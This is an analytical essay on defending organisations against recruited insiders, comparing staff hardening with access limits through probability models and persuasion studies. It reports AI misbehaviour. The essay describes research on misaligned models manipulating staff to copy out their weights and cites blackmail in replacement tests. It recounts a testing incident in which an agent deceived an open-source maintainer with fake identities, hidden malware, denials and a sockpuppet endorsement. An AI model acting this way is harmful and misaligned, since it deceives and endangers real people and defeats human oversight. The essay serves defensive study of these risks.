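# Limiting what one recruited insider can do, or making everyone harder to recruit

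## How an insider might be recruited, and two ways to defend

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or decisions, such as an administrator who holds the master passwords, a technician with a key to the laboratory freezer, a contractor who services the cameras or a director whose signature releases a shipment. Organisations have to grant such access to get work done, but anyone who has it is a person someone else might want to recruit. A recruited insider is one whom another party has persuaded, induced, threatened or deceived into serving its ends, whether or not the insider knows it.

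Spies and criminals have long recruited insiders. A person can now use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to find insiders and try to recruit them, and an AI system might do the same with nobody directing it. One recruit is enough if a single engineer can copy a company's most valuable files. An organisation can respond by making its people harder to recruit, or by arranging access so that any single recruit can do little. Money and staff patience are limited, so it matters which defence an organisation relies on more, and for which jobs.

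### Why an AI system might turn to people

In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) consider a company that uses its newest model internally to write code and help with research. They suppose that the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal contrary to those of its developers or users. Whatever the goal, such a model would have reason to escape the company's restrictions, for instance by copying its own weights to an outside server. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

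Even if the model has no permission to read the file that holds its weights, an employee can grant it wider access, pass on a password or copy the file. Dassanayake and colleagues cite security research that treats people as the weakest link, and they add that staff at many levels would deal with the model in their ordinary work, which gives it many potential targets. The model would not tire, and it could try to recruit several employees at once while learning personal details about them. Its training data probably include a good deal of what intelligence officers and psychologists have written about recruitment. If the company is racing its competitors, the model could also use that as an argument for skipping precautions.

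The evidence for this was thin in mid-2025. The most striking result came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In simulated scenarios where Claude Opus 4 faced replacement, it tried to blackmail an engineer 84% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often a real engineer would give in. Dassanayake and colleagues themselves thought that the models of the time, though as persuasive as people in some experiments, probably could not sustain a manipulation campaign in the real world.

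### The methods of recruitment

Their taxonomy has three branches. Incentivisation changes what the target stands to gain or lose, so that helping becomes the sensible choice. Persuasion changes the target's beliefs or values, so that the target helps of their own accord. Deception gives the target a false belief that leads them to help. The table shows the two subtypes of each branch, with invented workplace examples.

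| Method | What the recruiter does | Example at work |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement (incentivisation) | Offers a reward | A recruiter promises an engineer a fortune for a copy of the model weights |
| Coercion (incentivisation) | Threatens a penalty | A recruiter learns of an administrator's affair and threatens to reveal it unless she switches off a security log |
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons that are valid, or look valid | An AI assistant argues from real figures that a safety test is redundant, and a manager drops it |
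| Non-rational persuasion | Plays on social, emotional or cognitive biases | After months of friendly help, an assistant asks a lonely night-shift operator for a small favour, then a larger one |
| Explicit deception | Says something false | A caller posing as the head of IT tells a new starter to reset a password |
| Implicit deception | Leaves out something that matters | An assistant recommends a software update and omits that it opens a connection to the outside |

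Recruiters can combine these methods. Someone who forges compromising material to blackmail an employee is using both deception and coercion. Recruitment can also be very slow. In one scenario that Dassanayake and colleagues sketch, an AI system assigned to safety research first earns trust through useful work. It then presents each request for wider access as a way to speed up safety breakthroughs, so no single request looks like recruitment. By the end, an informal network of staff argue on the system's behalf and believe they are advancing safety.

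Which defenses work depends largely on whether the recruit knows what is going on. A bribed engineer knows he is breaking a rule, so he will pick a quiet hour, delete the traces and lie to a colleague who asks. A course on spotting fake messages won't stop him, but a background check that turns up gambling debts might, and so might a rule that keeps the files out of his reach. An employee who has been tricked hides nothing, because she thinks she is doing her job. A background check may find nothing wrong with her record. Training can help her, and so can any colleague she consults, since she will describe the request openly. But she will also repeat the false story in good faith, and a colleague who trusts her may believe it too.

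Some recruits fit neither description. A blackmailed employee knows what she is doing but doesn't want to do it, so a confidential place to ask for help may allow her to stop. Dassanayake and colleagues also describe an employee who becomes a passionate advocate for an AI system because it has convinced him that its interests matter morally and that its restrictions are unfair to it. He knows which rule he is breaking and believes he is right to break it, so a check for greed or debt would miss him.

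The same authors expect staff to find bribes and threats fairly easy to recognise, persuasion harder and deception very hard, but they have no measurements to support this. Even staff who recognise a bribe may accept it.

### The test agent and the software maintainer

A year after that paper, an AI agent did try to talk real people into helping it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models, describes the case in its *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026. AISI staff ran an exercise 122 times with seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AI agents practise hacking. To see the most the models could do, they gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse for hacking.

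In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are not a basis for ranking the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI has not established that the two ran under matching conditions, and that most of the actions belong to a few connected chains of behaviour, driven largely by one Mythos 5 agent.

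That agent had been searching the internet for anything connected with its exercise when it found myNetwork, an unrelated network-scanning program on GitHub, where programmers share code and review one another's changes. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the developer's email address used a domain the agent had already seen inside its test environment, and the agent wrongly concluded that infecting myNetwork would give it control of a machine in the simulated network.

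To get its code in, the agent needed either approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, or the maintainer's login. It tried to get both by researching the maintainer, sending emails under invented names (some with malicious downloads), and submitting a change that combined a working bug fix with hidden malware.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, posted a public warning that the change contained malware. The agent denied it and altered the code to hide what it had done. It also opened a second account in the name of "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, who reported having reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026), a blogger who reproduces parts of the institute's technical report, includes a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to post the endorsement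 a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two would look uncoordinated. The agent's original account then thanked "Brandt" for the independent verification. In Dassanayake and colleagues' list of techniques, this is manufactured social proof, a false impression of widespread support.

Demir recalls in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters story, that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons".

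The attempt recruited nobody, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The set-up made such behaviour more likely than in ordinary use. The agent had open internet access, filters were missing, and it had no instruction to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt also led it to believe that the exercise had no solution within its intended scope. Digi24's *Cum a prins un student un agent AI* carries Anthropic's reply to Reuters, which said that the test conditions do not represent any of its production models. Anthropic plans its own assessment of the transcripts. AISI cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or whether the agent understood that the people were real.

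The agent also had no evident secret goal, unlike the schemer that Dassanayake and colleagues have in mind. It was trying to finish the task its testers had set. That is only partly reassuring, because it means that ordinary persistence at a hard problem can lead an agent to deceive real people. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour either, since AISI reports that in some runs agents overstepped even though they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise as intended. The institute adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

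### Susceptibility and leverage

Two quantities describe what was at stake in that exchange and in any other attempt to recruit an insider. Susceptibility, written *p*, is the probability that a capable recruiter who tried would succeed with a given person. Debt, resentment or a bad week can raise it, and so can a recruiter who happens to have found the right argument. Demir resisted, but by his own account he wavered, and another student on another day might have deleted the warning and apologised.

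Susceptibility also varies between people, and the variation may matter more than the average, because a recruiter who can easily approach hundreds of staff doesn't need to persuade the typical one. The susceptible tail is the few people in a group whose susceptibility is far above the rest. Dassanayake and colleagues raise this concern about bribery, saying that AI companies attract talented and highly ambitious staff, a small fraction of whom might compromise security for extreme personal gain. For the same reason, they want tests of safeguards to include evidence that the people or AI stand-ins in the trial are at least as susceptible as the most susceptible employee.

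Leverage is the greatest harm that one person can do alone before others can stop it. It depends on what the person can access and how quickly others would notice and could act. An engineer who can send the model weights to an outside server in an evening has enormous leverage, because nobody can retrieve the copy. A colleague whose changes are held until someone else reads them the next morning has much less. Even a small project can give its maintainer a surprising amount of leverage. The Hacker News reports that the myNetwork change, if it had gone through, would have compromised anyone developing the program and, through later releases, anyone who downloaded the installer.

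### Where each measure belongs

Hardening means lowering susceptibility across a workforce through training, selection or support. Training teaches people to recognise an approach. It may also raise the report rate, the probability that a person who resists an attempt reports it. A report protects colleagues the recruiter has not yet contacted. Vetting is a form of selection that checks people's background and reliability before and during access, and keeps some of the more susceptible people away from sensitive work. Support includes help with debt, or a confidential adviser for an employee under threat.

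Other measures limit what each person can do alone instead of trying to change the person. Least privilege gives people only the access their task needs, for only as long as the task needs it, so an engineer repairing the billing system cannot open the weights. Separation of duties splits a sensitive process so that no one person performs every step. For example, the employee who orders a dangerous material never signs for its delivery. Multi-party authorization requires two or more authorized people to approve a sensitive action before it runs.

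Insider-risk programmes are organised efforts to notice, assess and respond to signs that an insider may cause harm, and they do some of both. Getting help for an employee in financial trouble lowers her susceptibility. Suspending her account within minutes of an unusual download lowers her leverage, because she has less time to act.

Dassanayake and colleagues group both strategies under "fortification". They recommend awareness training for staff and technical limits on what a compromised employee can do, such as the tiers of access that the research organisation RAND has described for protecting model weights. They do not rank the two, but they observe that well-designed access rules force an AI system to manipulate people more before it can do harm. The strategies also depend on each other. A rule that requires two approvals makes the recruiter's work harder only to the extent that the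 second approver is hard to recruit. Making staff harder to recruit lowers the chance of a recruitment but does not limit the damage if one succeeds.

In the myNetwork episode, training might have made the maintainer quicker to distrust a helpful stranger with a bug fix. A rule requiring two approvals would have forced the agent to persuade a second person with authority over the project or steal a second login. The fake second reviewer, "Lena Brandt", could sway a maintainer who was deciding alone, but her endorsement would not have counted under a rule that accepted only authorised approvals.

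## How the numbers compare

To compare the two measures, suppose a thousand employees of an AI company can copy its model weights, and a recruiter needs only one of them. The company can pay for training that makes each employee half as likely to be recruited, or it can limit access to the weights to twenty people.

All the inputs are illustrative, because good measurements don't exist. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel transcript, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan recalls that a journal exchange with Matthew Bunn of Harvard made both men aware that they lacked good empirical work on the subject. The fake messages that companies send to test their own staff provide a rough yardstick for *p*. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives median click rates of 1.4% for emails and 2% for lures by phone, taken from the telecoms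 company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. Clicking a link is a much smaller step than handing over weights, but a patient recruiter has better methods than a mass email. So *p* = 1% is only a convenient starting value.

### When one recruit is enough

Each person refuses with probability 1 − p. If the refusals are independent, meaning that one person's answer gives no clue to another's, the chance that all N people refuse is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one agrees is therefore

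1 − (1 − p)^N

With *N* = 1,000 and *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one recruit is 99.996%, and the recruiter can expect about ten. Training that halves *p* lowers the chance to 99.3%. Cutting *N* to 20 while keeping *p* at 1% lowers it to 18%.

While the risk is small, it is roughly *N* times *p*, so dividing either the number of people or their susceptibility by fifty has much the same effect. With a thousand people, the company could also reach 18% by lowering *p* to about 0.02%. In practice, though, a company can remove 980 people from an access list, whereas a course that made staff fifty times harder to recruit would be extraordinary.

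N also has to be the number of people the recruiter actually approaches. A spy who can approach only ten people has a 9.6% chance of success whether twenty or a thousand people have access, as long as he knows who they are. Cutting access to twenty people helps against a recruiter who would otherwise have tried hundreds, as an AI system used across a whole company could.

In July 2020, hackers got into Twitter's systems by deceiving only four employees, as Cooley recounts on a New York University website. They telephoned employees and claimed to work in the company's own IT department.

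The formula also shows how strict a safety threshold has to be. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, for example, that a developer might want 99% confidence that its model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts on each task in a set of manipulation tests. If attempts on real employees succeeded 0.1% of the time, a model that tried all thousand would still have a 63% chance of recruiting at least one. Another example they give is limiting the risk that a model copies out its own weights to one in a million per year. If there were one recruitment campaign a year and a single recruit was enough, each person with access would need a *p* of about one in 20 million, even with access cut to twenty people.

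These figures describe one campaign, but risk builds up over time. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same expression to study secrets, where one leaker can expose everyone. He used three exposed cases to estimate the yearly chance that a given participant talks: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and a scandal over FBI forensics. His estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to about 250 in a million, although he chose his figures to make leaks look as rare as the cases allowed.

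Grimes concluded that conspiracies of a thousand or more people quickly become untenable. A secret shared by a thousand people is more likely than not to come out after about three years at his highest estimate of *p*, and after about 170 years at his lowest. The result therefore depends heavily on *p*, even when the estimates are based on real cases. Recruitment risk also grows with repeated attempts. If each of the twenty people with access had a fresh 1% chance of agreeing in each of ten campaigns, the chance of recruiting at least one of them would rise from 18% after the first campaign to 87% after the tenth.

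### When the recruiter needs two

A rule that requires two people to act together changes the calculation. The recruiter now fails if nobody agrees and also if exactly one person does, so the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N − 1)

For twenty people at p = 1%, the chance of at least two recruits is 1 − 0.818 − 0.165, or about 1.7%, compared with 18% without the rule. The same calculation works for any number of required recruits. *TEE-BFT* (2025), a paper on pricing the security of data centres, uses it to find the chance that enough providers collude.

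| What the recruiter needs | p = 1% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 1,000 people | 99.996% | 99.3% |
| Any two of 1,000 people | 99.95% | 96.0% |
| Any one of 20 people | 18% | 9.5% |
| Any two of 20 people | 1.7% | 0.45% |
| Any three of 20 people | 0.10% | 0.013% |

The second row shows that who may sign matters at least as much as how many signatures are required. A company that lets any employee approve any colleague's request gets little protection from a two-person rule, because with about ten recruits to expect among a thousand staff, the recruiter will almost certainly have the two it needs. A third signature barely helps, since the chance of finding three recruits among a thousand is still 99.7%. In the smaller pool, a third signature cuts the risk from 1.7% to 0.10%.

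A large pool does much less harm if the requester can't choose the approver. Suppose the recruiter has already recruited one engineer, and software picks a colleague at random to review her request. The chance that this colleague will also cooperate with the recruiter is 1%, whether the pool holds twenty people or a thousand. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) reports a similar result for randomly drawn juries. Once a jury has 21 members, the risk that dishonest jurors control the verdict depends on the size of the jury and the share of dishonest people in the pool, and hardly at all on the size of the pool.

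However, random choice protects only the first request. If the engineer can withdraw a refused request and submit it again to someone new, the chance that at least one of fifty unreported tries succeeds is about 39%. The system therefore has to record refusals and act on them. Freezing the request after the first refusal keeps the chance at 1%, and allowing three tries raises it to 3%.

Attackers do use repetition. According to DomainTools' summary of Verizon's 2025 report, 14% of social-engineering incidents involved prompt bombing, in which an attacker repeatedly sends a user requests to approve a login. The 39% does not apply here because the attacker keeps asking the same person, but a limit on repeated requests would help in both cases.

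Requiring a second person can also give an attacker a new way in. After the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 in March 2015, several airlines required a second person to stay in the cockpit whenever one pilot left. *Applying the Isabelle Insider Framework to Airplane Security* (2020) notes that some German airlines later dropped the rule. One drawback was that the door stayed open longer while one person left and another entered, which gave a terrorist more time to get in.

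The paper compares the danger under each rule. Under the one-person rule, the danger is roughly the chance that the pilot left alone is an insider, plus the chance that an attacker gets through the door as the other pilot leaves. Under the two-person rule, it is the chance that an attacker gets through during the longer exchange. If the danger is greater under the two-person rule, the airline should keep the one-person rule. An approval rule at a software company may create a similar risk, for example if the company gives the second person a copy of the sensitive file to review.

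### A few very susceptible people

So far everyone has had the same *p*. Suppose instead that ten of the thousand employees each have a 50% chance of agreeing, and that the company makes the other 990 completely immune. This lowers average susceptibility to 0.5%, the same level the training programme achieved earlier, but the chance that at least one of the ten agrees is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%.

Hardening can still work here if it reaches the right people. If help cut each of the ten people's chance of being recruited from 50% to 5%, the chance that at least one is recruited would fall to 40%. Taking them off sensitive work would be better still, but the company would have to find nearly all of them. The chance would be 97% if it missed five and 50% if it missed one.

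Limiting access works even if the company doesn't know who the ten are. If it picked twenty of the thousand at random to hold access, there would be about a four in five chance that none of the ten were on the list. The chance that the recruiter gets one of the twenty would be just under 10%.

Companies don't assign access at random. If the few ambitious people who might take a bribe also tend to hold the jobs with the most access, the twenty may include more of them than a random selection would.

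### What reporting changes

Hardening has looked weak because the recruiter could try person after person at no cost. Reports put an end to that. Suppose that approaches come one at a time and the first report stops the campaign. Each approach then has three possible outcomes. The person agrees, with probability p. The person refuses and reports it, with probability (1 − p)r, where *r* is the report rate. Or the person refuses and keeps quiet, and the recruiter moves on to the next. Silent refusals only prolong the campaign, so the chance that it ends in a recruit is

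p / (p + (1 − p)r)

This assumes the recruiter never runs out of people to approach, which makes almost no difference in a workforce of a thousand. At p = 1% and r = 5%, the chance of success is 17% and the campaign lasts about seventeen approaches on average. If r rises to 20%, the chance of success falls to 5% and the average campaign to about five approaches.

These two report rates are close to real figures, at least for phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. DomainTools quotes Verizon's finding that recently trained users reported about 21% of these emails, compared with a base rate of 5%. People may be slower to report an offer of money or a threat to expose an affair.

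On these numbers, a thousand employees who report a fifth of the approaches they refuse are safer than twenty who never report any. The recruiter succeeds 5% of the time against the first group and 18% against the second. The size of the first group hardly matters, because someone will probably report the recruiter before he has approached many of them. If the twenty report 5% of the approaches they refuse, the recruiter's chance falls to 12%, which is still higher than against the thousand. Teaching staff to report may do more than teaching them to resist. For a thousand employees, starting from *p* = 1% (the chance that an employee agrees) and *r* = 5% (the share of refused approaches reported), halving *p* cuts the recruiter's chance from 17% to 9%, while raising *r* to 20% cuts it to 5%.

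An AI system could get round this by writing to many people at the same time. If it contacts twenty people at once, it has an 18% chance of recruiting at least one, no matter how reliably the others report it. Those reports may still expose the attempt, since the chance that at least one of the twenty refuses and reports is 64% at r = 5% and 99% at r = 20%. *TEE-BFT* uses an expression of the same form for the risk of detection, 1 − (1 − q)^m, where q is the chance of being caught through any one member and m is the number of people in the coalition.

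Such a report helps only if the security team can act before the recruit does the damage, so its value depends on the recruit's leverage.

Hardening also cuts risk by a larger factor once an access rule requires more than one person. When recruiting any one of twenty people is enough, halving *p* roughly halves the risk, from 18% to 9.5%. When the recruiter needs any two of the twenty, the same training cuts the risk almost fourfold, from 1.7% to 0.45%, because both people have to agree and so, at these low levels, the risk is roughly proportional to *p* squared. With three required signatures, halving *p* cuts the risk by a factor of seven and a half.

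The one-in-a-million limit is hard to meet with either strategy alone. With twenty people and no two-person rule, each person's *p* would have to be 1 in 20 million. The rule raises that to about 1 in 14,000, which is more than a thousand times higher, but a *p* of 1% would still be about 140 times too high.

### Where the assumptions mislead

All these figures rest on the assumption that people decide independently. But colleagues read the same messages and trust the same managers, so a story that convinces one may well convince another. In the extreme case where everyone gives the same answer, and that answer is yes 1% of the time, the chance of at least one recruit among a thousand people would be 1%, not 99.996%. But a recruiter who had won over the requester would be certain to win over the approver too. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance that at least one person is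 recruited and understates the chance that a second safeguard fails once the first has failed.

The formulas also treat *p* as fixed, but it depends on the method. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports a median click rate 40% higher for phone and text lures than for email, although its chart of such tests covers only 35 campaigns. A recruiter who learns from each refusal should do better on later attempts, in which case the formulas understate the risk. They overstate it if staff have heard about earlier attempts and grown wary.

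Susceptibility may rise with the number of people who have access. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 5.1 million Americans held security clearances in 2014, about 1.5% of the population, and that vetting often becomes less reliable as more people need clearances. If he is right, a company that shortens its access list can also vet the remaining people more carefully, and the formulas understate the benefit of a shorter list.

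Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan simulated part of that argument in *How a System Backfires*. His simulation multiplies the number of guards by the chance that any one of them is an infiltrator to get the number of infiltrators, and that chance rises as supervisors have more guards to watch. As the site hires more guards, security improves at first, then declines before reaching the desired level.

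A group can also be too small. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) accepts that more guards mean a higher chance that one is an insider, but he points out that a very small force may not have enough people to keep two on every critical task. Making the existing guards work longer hours can leave them tired and lower their morale, which might make some of them easier to recruit. A company that gives access to three people and keeps them on call every night could raise *p* in the same way, and the formulas would then make its short list look safer than it is.

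Bunn's reply also shows that a small change in assumptions can greatly change the result. In one of Sagan's examples, each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, because people slack when they think others will do the work. By the sixth guard, the force is useless. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each one added, and the force became far more effective than it ever was in Sagan's version and never became useless. He had no public data to show which assumption was more accurate.

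The formulas also assume that the recruiter approaches people in no particular order. A recruiter who can identify the most susceptible people will start with them, and reporting then protects much less than the figures suggest. A recruiter who works one by one through the ten people who agree half the time succeeds before anyone reports 83% of the time, even at r = 20%. This error always makes the defender look safer than they are, and it grows as recruiters get better at working out who is in debt or angry with the boss.

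The formulas include the number of recruits but not what each one can do. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, system administrators appear about as often as ordinary users among the insiders who deliberately misused their access. Administrators were rare in that group in most earlier years, and the report calls the change concerning because their jobs give them much more access to data.

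Treating every recruit as equally harmful overstates the danger from most employees and understates it from administrators. It also ignores the benefit of least privilege, which can make a recruit nearly harmless without changing *p*. And it makes a company look safer when it goes from a thousand people with a little access each to twenty who can reach everything. The chance that at least one is recruited falls from near certainty to 18%, but the harm that person can do may be far greater.

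## The case for making everyone harder to persuade

Access rules limit only actions that require access, so of the two strategies, only hardening people against persuasion addresses influence over their opinions. Suppose a company's newest AI model would gain if the company dropped a safety test, and a committee of managers will decide. The model could get the test dropped without a password or a restricted file if a few respected engineers, after weeks of working with it, come to believe the test is a waste of time and argue against it in meetings. Least privilege can't prevent this, because giving opinions is part of the engineers' job. Requiring two signatures won't help if both managers have honestly come to agree with the engineers.

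Hardening also reaches people whose access the company can't cut. Somebody has to be able to restart the servers at three in the morning, and a project with a single maintainer has no second reviewer. Hardening takes little time, since an employee can read a warning in a minute and nobody has to wait for a colleague's approval afterwards. It also strengthens any two-person rule already in place, and it can lead people to report a recruiter who approaches them.

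How much all this is worth depends on how far a company can actually lower *p*.

### Forewarning and inoculation

Forewarning means telling people that someone will try to persuade them. People tend to resist a message when they see a motive behind it, much as a shopper discounts praise from a salesman on commission.

Inoculation adds practice by exposing people to a weakened form of an argument so that they build defences against the full-strength version. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, traces the idea to William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. People first have to feel the threat, meaning they realise that their own position is open to attack, and then work out the counter-arguments before they need them. At a company, a trainer might play the recruiter, ask for a harmless favour and then a larger one, and have the group decide when they should have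 stopped. A lecture on why the rules are sensible would leave out the threat, and McGuire found that kind of support weaker.

A recruiter will probably use a story the trainer never thought of. Komissarov cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that inoculation also protected people against arguments the treatment had not covered. In one field experiment, researchers showed 90-second inoculation videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users at roughly five cents a view, and viewers became better at identifying manipulative content. Komissarov wants to use the same method against the ways AI systems mislead people, but presents that use as untested.

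Recognising a trick doesn't always improve a person's judgement. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which inoculation made people more discerning without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies, with 7,286 participants in total, in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify the tactic but didn't make them better at telling true from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

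### Warnings about AI persuaders

The most encouraging result so far comes from a four-sentence warning. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that chatbots can sound confident while presenting only one side, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Participants then talked with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. Everyone rated their views before and after the conversation.

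Across both studies combined, the warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second study, also telling some people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference. General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not significant. The lack of a significant drop would matter to a company whose staff have to keep using AI tools.

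The halving is less certain than the interval makes it look. On a 100-point scale, people in the control groups shifted by 8.4 points on average and the pooled reduction was about 2 points, which suggests a cut of about a quarter. The higher percentage comes from calculating the reduction separately for each topic or chatbot strategy and then averaging, which gives the topics different weights. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, whereas an employee may have read it in an induction course two years earlier.

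Fan, Ge and colleagues gave people more to do in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026). About half of their 274 participants watched a video on the history of AI. The rest played the part of a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and picking the response that would earn the highest reward. These exercises also showed them how a model can use emotional appeals. Each participant then met an AI agent that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel.

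The tutorial lowered the odds that the agent succeeded by 42%. Odds are the ratio of yes to no, so if half the people would otherwise have agreed, the tutorial would reduce that share to about 37%. The result barely reached statistical significance (p = .045, where *p* is the significance measure, not susceptibility), and the data are consistent with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4% to 65%. Among those who paid, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the agent with no cause. A company would want that pattern, but it could be chance, because each of the six groups had only about 46 people and not all of them paid.

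Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether people who notice manipulation also resist it. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI assistant that was scripted to flatter them, push particular brands or use other manipulative techniques at set points. A separate program monitored the conversation. It briefed some participants beforehand and alerted others when it detected manipulation. Half of each group also had to type a response.

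Without help, participants followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. A simple alert on the spot reduced this to 53.7%. The briefings beforehand made no significant difference, and requiring a typed response did not improve the alerts. Few participants in any group noticed the manipulation, and 80% never flagged a manipulative message. Participants flagged flattery least often, at 4%, and followed it most often, at 77%.

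So the alert made people more resistant but no more observant, which would lower *p* and leave the report rate unchanged. The briefings did little, which seems to conflict with Orchinik and Rand's result, but a real effect can easily go undetected in groups of about thirty people. The task was also harder, because the manipulation was mixed in with useful advice, as it probably would be at work. Alerts have a weakness too, because people gradually stop heeding a warning they see every day.

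### How strong the persuaders are

Any drop in susceptibility has to be weighed against the recruiter's skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On questions of British policy, AI systems moved opinions about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and stood to win up to £1,000.

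The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. People could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Nobody has tried Orchinik and Rand's warning in this set-up. If it halved the AI's effect on opinions, the AI would still be about as persuasive as a professional canvasser talking to someone who had not been warned. The warning also might not come to mind, because participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The agent in the myNetwork case also used human names to hide what it was.

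The AI's edge seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were very poor at telling which claims were false, so a course on spotting lies may not help much. A habit of never agreeing to anything during the conversation might help more, though no one has tested that either. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The researchers took no measurements in between, so it isn't clear how long an employee would have to wait for the effect to fade.

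### What happens in workplaces

Many employers already run something close to a trial of hardening. They send staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of such tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital system had randomly assigned staff to five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training page when they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error message.

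Training lowered the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, a relative drop of about 9.5%. The choice of bait mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Staff who had finished the hospital's compulsory yearly security course within the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it.

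One reason is that few people absorbed the training. Only staff who clicked in a test saw it, typically about a tenth of the total, and more than half of those left the page within ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later, although people who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with. Staff who finished several static pages did worse with each additional page.

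An earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, which followed 14,000 corporate employees for 15 months, found no benefit from this kind of training and some sign of harm. A later, smaller study by the same team found a small improvement, but emails that simply warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well. Ho and colleagues take this to mean that the reminder helps and the lesson adds little. If they are right, this favours short warnings over courses.

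*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is much more positive. It followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies for a year, and those who completed training after failing a test were on average 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. The figure is hard to interpret without a matching group of people who failed and got no training, because an employee who falls for the holiday-policy email in March will very probably pass the Outlook one in April with or without training.

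Being caught by a test email may even make people less careful. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 test campaigns on 19,341 university staff. After allowing for lasting differences between people, they estimate that clicking on one test and seeing the advice page raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suspect staff learn that clicking has no consequences. The effect largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or explicitly urged people to report suspicious messages.

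### From averages to the most susceptible

The table applies each measured reduction to a starting *p* of 1%, as if it would carry over unchanged to recruitment.

| Measure | Reduction found | Recruiter needs any one of 20 | Recruiter needs any two of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% | 1.7% |
| Phishing training (Ho and colleagues) | 9.5% | 17% | 1.4% |
| Alert during the conversation (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | 25% | 14% | 1.0% |
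| Role-play tutorial (Fan and colleagues) | 42% (odds) | 11% | 0.6% |
| Warning before the conversation (Orchinik and Rand) | 48% | 10% | 0.5% |

Even the best of these would help only modestly where one recruit is enough, though it would be useful alongside a two-person rule. But the last row uses a smaller shift in opinion as a stand-in for a smaller chance of saying yes, and none of the studies measured anything like betraying an employer. An engineer who copies the model weights could lose her career or go to prison, while someone who changes their mind about housing policy loses nothing, so most people would presumably be much harder to recruit than the participants were to persuade. On the other hand, the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a real recruiter could spend months befriending someone.

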